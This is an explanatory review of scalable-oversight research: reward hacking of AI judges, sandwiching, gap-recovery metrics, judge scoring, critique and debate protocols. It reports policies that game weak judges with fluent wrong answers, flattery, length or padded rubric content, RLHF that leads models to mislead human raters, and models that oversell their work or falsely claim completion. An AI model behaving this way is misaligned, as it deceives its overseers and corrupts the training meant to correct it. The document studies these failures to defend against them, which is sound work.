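# Scalable oversight: the open technical questions and which approaches are most tractable in the near term

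## What scalable oversight is for

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. The work might be a long proof, a large change to a company's software, or a study whose conclusions nobody has tested yet. The supervisor might be a person or another AI system. This matters because developers train today's systems largely by grading their output, and a grader who cannot tell good work from bad will sometimes reward bad work.

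The term dates from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed scalable oversight as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem is how to train a system when people can check its behavior only occasionally. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot should throw out candy wrappers but put a stray phone aside for its owner. The people in the office could say whether it got this right, but nobody can question them after every training episode. So the robot trains mostly on signals that are easy to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these only roughly track what the designers wanted.

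That picture assumes that a correct verdict exists and that someone could supply it with enough effort. A later definition, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), drops this assumption. As quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it concerns "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Extra hours of review help less when the reviewer lacks the relevant skills.

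### How a judge's verdicts train a model

A language model such as Claude or GPT first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour in a second phase called post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and the score the *reward*. The *judge* is the person or model whose verdict supplies the reward.

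A small experiment shows the machinery. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two policies, tiny by current standards, on school-level word problems in arithmetic. At each step the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. A second language model, the judge, read the problem and the answer, without the answer key, and replied Yes or No to the question of whether the final answer was correct. The strength of its leaning towards Yes became a reward *r* between 0 and 1. The algorithm then compared each answer with the other seven answers to the same problem:

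$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The update makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. An answer's truth affects the update only through *r*. If the judge scores a wrong answer above a right one, the update pushes the policy towards the wrong answer.

The reward can come from people, a model or a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people's ratings. People are too slow to rate every attempt, so the standard method first trains a reward model to predict their ratings and then trains the policy against those predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a textbook account of this method.

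Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gets its ratings from a model rather than from people. An early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), used a written list of principles to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers, without any human labels for harm. One stated motive was to "scale supervision".

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program checks the policy's output, for example by comparing a final number with the known answer or running code against a set of tests.

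RLVR has the most dependable reward, but it can be used for the fewest tasks because someone has to be able to write a program that scores the output. RLAIF can be used for any task that a developer can describe to an AI judge, though its reward is only as good as the judge.

### Reward hacking

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution and previously of the UK's AI Security Institute, illustrated this with the board game Go in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If a developer trains a Go program only against one opponent of fixed, modest strength, the program soon finds moves that beat this opponent but that a strong player would punish. Its win rate rises while its play gets worse, and it loses badly to strong opponents.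 Irving, once an amateur of about first-dan rank, says his own play gets worse in the same way when he plays too many handicap games against weak players.

In this analogy, the weak opponent is the judge and the win rate is the reward. The problem can be remedied in Go because stronger opponents exist and the rules settle who won. A developer with a weak judge and no answer key has no stronger judge to turn to and nothing to settle which answers are correct.

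Wang's experiment shows the same pattern. When a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained against a judge of equal size, the judge's acceptance rate on fresh problems rose from 78% to 99% over 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy on them fell from 61% to 43%. Wang then ran the same recipe with the true answers as the reward, and accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge caused the decline, not the training method. The wrong answers that were accepted were ordinary and fluent. In one, which a judge nearly five times the policy's size accepted, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and every step is right until the last, which gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

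People make the same kind of mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF, which was not intended to make the model persuasive, did not make it any better at the tasks, but it raised the volunteers' rate of accepting wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

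One response is for developers to write the judge a rubric for each question, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. The reward is the weighted share of items that the judge ticks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-ended questions in medicine and science. They looked at items for which the policy had newly begun to get credit, and measured the share of these credits that a panel of three much stronger models unanimously rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Both judges failed in much the same ways, for instance by ticking an item that required two things when the answer supplied one.

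The strong judge was not enough either. Training made the model's answers more complete but less accurate, and judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model. The rubrics had mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the model learned to add more of it. A better judge cannot fix this, because the developers asked it to look for the wrong things.

Policies can also exploit programs that check their outputs, but not in the same way they exploit model judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy games the explicit rules of the check. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the typical exploits against a model judge are flattery, self-praise and sheer length, which are harder to detect automatically.

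### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Whether a developer can fall back on a program depends on the task. The usual terms, "crisp" and "fuzzy", come from the alignment researcher Jan Leike's November 2024 post "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain the distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such test, and competent people may disagree about the result. Most work lies between the two.

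Fuzzy tasks are a problem mainly when human judgment on them is *systematically* wrong. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, but people judge this almost perfectly, so their verdicts work well as a reward. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when a developer collects many verdicts, but averaging does not remove a mistake that every judge shares, and training then steers the policy towards it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves needed. A panel of those physicists would have rewarded papers on the aether, even though its judgments were consistent and well informed.

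Current models seem to fall short roughly where this account predicts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one practitioner's experience, but benchmarks may miss the problem because their makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Anecdotal evidence in *benchmarking real work* suggests that models do worse on tasks that a person has to grade.

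### When the policy overtakes the judge

All this should get worse as models improve, because training removes the errors that the judge catches and leaves the ones it misses. When the policy is much weaker than the judge, the judge catches most of the policy's errors, so few remain after training. Once the policy takes on work that the judge could not have done, the judge misses a larger share of the errors.

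Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) created this situation at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge, and held back the answers to measure accuracy. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. Under plain RLAIF, the policy's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. When a program checked the answers instead, accuracy reached 77%. A developer without the answer key would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

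Kenton and colleagues say that hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, and they found that an even weaker judge was hacked faster. This could be because a weaker judge is worse at judging or because it is further behind the policy. Wang tried to separate these explanations with twelve pairings of small models, nearly all with a judge at least as large as the policy. How deep the hacking went varied with the judge's own skill, and the gap between judge and policy did not clearly matter. In one planned comparison, a judge with about six times the policy's parameters was hacked 3.5 times sooner than a more skilled judge with about five times. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that, under their weak judge, policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all showed nearly the same rise in false credit. Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to settle the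 question.

But even if only the judge's skill counts, that skill seems to decline as the policy's work gets better. Four of Wang's judges graded both the smaller and the larger policy before any training against a judge had begun. All four were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the larger policy had written them, though the difference was slight for the best judge.

Better judges do help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against ordinary judges hacked them severely, while policies trained against judges that could reason before ruling kept improving, as scored by a stronger model. But that model was also an AI judge, and a policy that had learned to fool both judges would have shown the same improvement. Irving believes that companies have for some time trained models on fuzzier tasks by having a model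 judge the results. He expects this to work up to a point, but says that "eventually it breaks down".

### The families of approach

The main proposals differ in what they give the judge to work with.

- In *critique*, a second model looks for flaws in an answer and reports them to the judge.
- In *debate*, two models argue against each other in front of the judge, so that exposing the other side's errors earns reward.
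- In *decomposition*, the best-known versions of which are iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, a judgment too hard to make in one go becomes a set of smaller ones that people can make.
- In *process supervision*, a close relative, the judge grades each step of the reasoning as well as, or instead of, the result.
- In *learning from weak labels*, a strong model trains on the verdicts of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will pick up the task and leave the supervisor's mistakes behind.
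- In *model examination*, developers train one model to question or inspect another and report what it finds.

Definitions of "scalable oversight" differ slightly. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term for methods that improve the reward itself and treat relying on generalisation, for example from weak labels, as the alternative. Kenton and colleagues include both, and this wider definition is more useful for comparing research programmes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step grading, and concludes that it is too early to rank them for AI agents in real use. Step-by-step grading has the best results in mathematics, where each step has a checkable answer, but open-ended work often has no such steps.

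### What "tractable" means

A research problem is tractable if work on it is likely to yield a checkable result within a year or two, using present models, staff and computing power. Amodei and colleagues used a similar test in 2016, when they chose problems "ready for experimentation today". For example, they suggested training a simple control system, such as one that balances a pole, while showing it the reward in only a random 10% of episodes, to see whether it learned nearly as fast as when it saw the reward in every episode. A researcher could run that experiment in an afternoon and know the answer. Tractable problems aren't necessarily important, though, and solving one may not be enough to achieve scalable oversight.

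People who argue about whether an approach "works" often conflate three questions: whether researchers can make progress on it soon, whether that progress would help in training the next generation of models, and whether the method would still work on systems far beyond human ability.

The answers to these questions can differ. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few model generations, according to Patel's summary of their interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. His answer to the second question is therefore yes, but his answer to the third is not a clear yes. Theoretical work can show the opposite pattern. Irving expects AI to speed up mathematical work on oversight because a computer can check a proof,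 so results could come soon, but a proof about an idealised model may still not help with next year's training run.

The three questions also call for different evidence. A team can answer the first by trying. It can approach the second as Kenton and colleagues did, by training a current model on problems whose answers the team withholds. Nobody can test the third directly, because all the data come from systems that people can still more or less supervise, and behaviour does not always carry over to new situations. Irving recalls that Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022, had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. When his team then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He says no scalable oversight method in use comes with a proof, even in a toy setting, that it would keep working at the level the third question concerns. He still thinks the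 problem is worth working on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI risk, thinks current human institutions cannot align superintelligence. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of their August debate records Irving signalling strong disagreement with this.

Researchers also disagree about how much time separates the second and third questions. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and Irving thinks two to three years is most likely. If either is right, a method that helps only with the next few generations of models may almost immediately have to handle systems far beyond human ability, and a project that needs two years to produce its first result could finish after such systems exist.

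## How progress is measured when nobody can grade the answers

If nobody can grade a model's work, a team testing an oversight method cannot tell whether the method helped. Researchers, including Kenton and colleagues, therefore test on tasks whose answers they already have. They keep the answers from both the judge and the training process, and use them only to score the result.

### Sandwiching

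Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, the best-known design of this kind, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and the less able group has to get expert-quality work out of it without the experts' help. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers use their own demonstrations and feedback to train a model to write short functions. People who cannot program then try to train a model to the same standard. In another, the people training a French–English translation model are fluent in only one of the two languages.

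A commenter on Cotra's post compared this to a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, working with a lawyer who does not know what the owner wants. The commenter argued that although people have had centuries to practise on that problem, an owner who also knows the law still tends to get a better contract.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic turned the idea into a procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In an inner loop, the non-experts try a method, look at what the model does, adjust, and stop once they are convinced that the model does the task well. The experts then grade the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model they supervised themselves. In an outer loop, the researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again. They want a method that lets the non-experts succeed on the first attempt, because with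 a superhuman model there will be no experts to correct them. For the same reason, Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must be "completely and totally absent from the training process".

Bowman and colleagues' own experiment relaxed two of these requirements. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. In one task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. In the other, they answered questions about a 5,000-word story under a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the story.

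| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. But the results for each task come from only four people, on 100 questions per condition. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each task who beat the model unaided and so didn't count as a non-expert. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor would never see. The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

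It is also unclear how much the participants oversaw the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. They suggest that some of the gains may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest.

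A participant working with a model can outscore it without catching any of its errors, by copying its answers to unfamiliar questions. Suppose the participant knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives a score of 55%. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the participant knows the answer. If the participant copies the model on every unfamiliar question, the score is 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%, well above what either scores alone. The advantage over the model disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

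Recchia and colleagues ran a study with 192 people on questions chosen to be outside their knowledge. They told participants that the model, a version of GPT-4, was right most of the time. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Showing people arguments for both answers before they talked to the model helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

### Performance gap recovered

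To report how much a method helped, many researchers use a score called performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced for strong models that learn from weaker ones. In general form, it is

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In the original version, as stated in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the floor is the weak supervisor's score and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on the true answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on the true answers.

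Suppose a supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and a new method brings the strong model to 72. The PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A second team runs the identical experiment but sets the floor at 68 instead of 60, because the strong model reaches 68 under ordinary training with the same supervisor. The second team's PGR is 4/12, or 33%.

This happens with real results too. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic to training recovered 45% of the gap. The policy reached 72.6% accuracy without a critic, which they used as the floor, and 74.7% with one, against a ceiling of 77.3%. If they had used the judge's own accuracy of 66.7% as the floor, which is closer to the original definition, the same run would have recovered 76%, but training without a critic would have recovered 56%. Both floors are valid, since the lower one measures how far the policy got beyond its judge and the higher one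 isolates what the critic added. Differences in PGR between papers may therefore reflect the choice of floor rather than the quality of the methods.

Small gaps also magnify noise. The gap in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is less than five points wide, and the ceiling comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point lower, the result would have been 57% instead of 45%. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with a 500-question mathematics test. When the researchers switched to 5,000 questions, the weak model's score fell from 11.4% to 9.3% and the ceiling rose slightly, so the gap widened by nearly a third.

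The ceiling also depends on what the researchers want to know. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the best method for training reward models on weak labels matched the ceiling on the kind of data used in training. On unfamiliar kinds of data, it fell 5.45 points short of models trained on true labels for those data. Only 0.23 points of this shortfall came from the weakness of the labels, so training on true labels from the original data would have left almost the same gap. A PGR near 100% on one task is therefore weak evidence about the next task, even when weak supervision causes little of the shortfall.

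### Scoring the judge

Researchers also want to know how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading when most answers are right. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all 100 is 90% accurate but useless. A judge that rejects eight of the ten wrong answers, but also ten right ones, is far more useful for training even though it is only 88% accurate.

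Two other measures put the judges in the right order. Both start from four counts: right answers accepted (*TP*), wrong answers rejected (*TN*), wrong answers accepted (*FP*) and right answers rejected (*FN*). Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and takes the plain average, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

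The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts track the truth, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TN \times TP - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{\text{accepted} \times \text{rejected} \times \text{right} \times \text{wrong}}}$$

The four terms under the square root are the number of answers the judge accepted, the number it rejected, the number that were right, and the number that were wrong.

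| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0.47 | 0 (by convention) |
| Rejects 8 of 10 wrong and 10 of 90 right | 88% | 0.75 | 0.54 |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 rather than accuracy because a model that argues for its own answer tends to push judges towards accepting it, and accuracy would hide this when most answers are right. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and their working definition of reward hacking is a fall in MCC during training.

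Neither measure reflects the different damage that the two kinds of error do. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer reinforces the policy's flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. It therefore helps to report the two error rates separately as well.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts have noted the specific errors in flawed solutions. Researchers can use these notes to check whether a judge who rejected a solution found the real flaw. A judge who rejects bad solutions on a hunch may do well on these problems but badly on harder ones.

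### Whether honesty pays

A judge can get even a perfect score without overseeing the model at all. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly pick the right answer when the questions are easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right more than 90% of the time on a sample of school-level word problems, so a judge who always believed it would be just as accurate.

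Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. They run the protocol twice, telling the model to argue for the true answer in one run and for a false one in the other, and record how strongly the judge believes it each time:

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

If the judge gives the honest model a probability of 0.8 and the lying model 0.6, the agent score difference (ASD) is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is 0, as it should be.

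The team released a software library for testing any protocol this way. In a small demonstration with 100 questions and one judge model, debate scored highest. The team acknowledges that the method works only because today's models will lie on request, and that a model with its own reasons to deceive might do so differently.

### Fair comparisons

A protocol's score means little without a baseline, and the easiest baseline to run is the judge alone. Elasky and colleagues use two versions. In one, the judge model solves the problem itself, which shows how hard the task is. In the other, it judges the proposed answer without help, which is ordinary RLAIF. A judge-alone baseline is too weak when the experimenters have hidden something from the judge, such as the story the questions are about. Almost any protocol that passes on parts of the story will then beat it, even if the judge reasons no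 better.

A stronger comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and several experiments have since found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate. But in those experiments the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Sudhir and colleagues object that debate's advantage over this version shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

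In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it believes. This baseline is harder to beat and closer to how people use AI systems. But its strength comes from the honesty of current models, so a protocol that only matches it today might still be valuable with a less honest model. Running both versions makes sense because each makes up for a weakness of the other.

Debate also uses more computing power than consultancy, which could by itself explain an advantage. Elasky and colleagues checked this on programming problems by giving the judge two independent consultants, and debate still did better. In studies with human judges, Recchia and colleagues would add simple deference as a baseline, since a protocol should at least outperform a person who accepts whatever the model says.

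A training experiment also needs a ceiling, usually the score that the same policy reaches under RLVR, to show how much room for improvement there was. If plain RLAIF already comes close to the ceiling, even an excellent protocol will show little improvement.

### The objection from checkable tasks

All these experiments use tasks that people can check. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its 2025 research agenda that tasks people can easily oversee may be "unusually amenable to alignment methods" and so hide the ways the methods fail.

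Kenton and colleagues note that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on a question of values than on a mathematics problem, where a definite answer constrains the argument. Burns and colleagues add that today's models have read a great deal of expert human work, so expert-level answers may be easier to elicit from them than knowledge that no person has written down.

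The agenda sets out three ways to gather evidence. One is to keep sandwiching, on tasks such as writing code, and accept that the results apply only to work humans can do. However, if the same techniques work in several domains and for people at several skill levels, Cotra sees no particular reason for them to fail just as the model passes the best human. That is plausible for a model slightly better than the experts, but much less so for one far beyond them. Researchers learn more from failures than from successes here, because a method that cannot get non-experts to expert level is unlikely to do better when there are no experts.

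Researchers can also start with a theoretical argument that a method will keep working on harder tasks, then test some of the argument's assumptions on ordinary tasks. Some theories of debate, for instance, assume that small errors in individual steps do not overturn the conclusion. A team can test this now by slightly altering what people or models say at each step and checking whether the final verdict changes. This avoids the need for superhuman test questions, but it covers only the assumptions that the theorists stated.

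The agenda's remaining proposal is a contest in which a red team trains a model to have bad goals, using any data and methods within a computing budget. A second team, which does not know what the red team did, then applies the oversight method to that model. The score is how much of the bad behaviour survives. This is the most direct answer to the objection, because the red team creates the failure and the task no longer has to produce it. The remaining doubt is whether bad goals planted by a red team are as hard to remove as ones that arise by themselves.

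### Testing without an answer key

Some researchers are trying to measure progress without known answers. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, count an answer as correct if no rival model can produce a specific, checkable objection that holds up. A panel of models, or a person if the panel disagrees, only has to decide whether one alleged mistake is real, rather than verify an entire 50-page proof.

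If the checkers are reliable, an objection they uphold proves the answer wrong. An answer that survives may still be wrong, because all the critics may miss the same error. In tests on mathematics with eight models, the method's rankings were stable and agreed well with those from conventional benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the comparison relied on answer keys, so it cannot show how the method performs where there are none. The method also requires errors that someone can point to, which rules out many fuzzy tasks. It ranks models, so a team would have to adapt it to compare oversight protocols.

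UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists tests that the institute still wants researchers to build. One is a set of debate questions on which a dishonest model could win with an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many parts that its opponent cannot find the flaw. Another would measure how well a reward model grades research advice, a task with no single right answer. The institute wants evidence that scores on this test do not rise simply because models improve generally with more computing power and more training on checkable tasks. It also asks for realistic problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. On most existing tests, switching to a newer model raises a team's scores even if its oversight method has not improved.

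## Critiques: a second model points out the flaws

Critique is the simplest of the main methods. One model writes an answer, a second model looks for flaws in it, and a judge reads the answer and the critique before giving a verdict. The judge can be a person or a model, and the critic is often a copy of the model that wrote the answer.

Critiques should help because checking a reported flaw is usually easier than finding one. A reviewer might read a long program for an hour without noticing that it fails on an empty list. If a critic points this out, the reviewer only has to follow the program through that one case. But sometimes the critique is as hard to judge as the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answering a hard economic question, which may depend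 on how the climate will change.

### The first critics

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a short summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some reviewers also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These reviewers found about 50% more flaws than those who saw no critiques.

The reviewers might have adopted bad critiques. To check, the researchers asked writers to plant a well-hidden flaw in their summaries and record what it was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

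The experiment also showed that a model can sometimes detect a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to each question, then compared two ways of choosing the better one. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The other used a person's rating of the severity of the flaw that the model named in each answer. On summaries, the model's estimate picked better answers, and larger models did not close the gap. The model apparently had information about quality that its critiques did not give the judge. Some of this information may have been useless to a judge, since the model could have learned to recognise the style of writers whose summaries tended to be poor. On addition and reading comprehension, the named flaws worked better than the estimate.

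Recchia and colleagues found a similar gap in later models. On graduate-level science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

### CriticGPT and invented flaws

Saunders and colleagues trained their critics to imitate critiques written by people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class critic for code. Raters often cannot tell whether a critique has missed something, so OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers tested their bugs on an existing critic, aiming for ones it missed at least a third of the time. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the reward was based on these rankings. Critics trained without planted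 bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often about which critique was better.

On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than programmers who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. Those programmers came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as how a particular software library works, so the best human reviewers might have done better.

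McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" examples this severely. Part of this difference comes from which examples the critic flagged rather than from any help it gave the reviewer, but both effects are useful to a developer cleaning up training data.

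The main problem was that the critic also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so more often than people. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The team made this trade-off adjustable. For each answer they generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda n$$

where *r* is the reward model's rating of the critique, *n* is the number of passages it criticises, and *λ* sets how much thoroughness counts. Raising *λ* catches more bugs and invents more. Programmers who edited the critic's output ended up with reviews that were about as thorough as the critic's own but had fewer false claims.

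McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best policy, because collecting data and training a policy separately for each setting was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. But they noted that it might not, because a critic may introduce consistent errors of its own into the labels, and training exploits such errors.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

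Elasky and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a weaker model as judge, and used the same stronger model as both answerer and critic. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The answerer and critic then argued for two rounds, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic. The judge could always see the whole problem and the answer.

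The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The table gives the gain over consultancy in macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally. Its last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

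| Answerer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge did its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

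Debate helped in three of the five pairings. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the gains in those three pairings range from about 7 to 16 points. In the other two, the experiment was large enough to detect a gain of about three to five points but could have missed a smaller one.

Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. These mistakes fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

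For example, one programming problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The answerer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so the program accepted some impossible requests. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a tree with three nodes, found that the total could not be less than 5 although the program would accept 3, and rejected the program.

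The later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. When the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases in the three successful pairings. Leaving out the rebuttals reduces the debate to an answer, a critique and a verdict, and for the larger Qwen pairing it cut the cost of judging a problem from 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the verdicts, though, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

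### A test to run before using a critic

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why results differed between the pairings. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's statement rather than take it as testimony and summarise it.

A larger critic does not always outperform its judge. Based on the counts Elasky and colleagues published, the larger Qwen critic had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.66 for its judge alone. The gpt-oss critic scored about 0.73, while its much smaller judge scored 0.79 without help. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this more obvious comparison could not have predicted where debate would help.

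In one case, the gpt-oss judge also failed to check the critic's objection against the program. The answerer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge responded with a table that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

A developer can test these conditions on a small sample of problems with known answers. The developer scores the critic and the unaided judge on the sample, then reads some of the judge's verdicts to see whether the judge checked the critic's claims. If the critic scores no better than the judge, or the judge does not check the claims, the developer can do without the critic.

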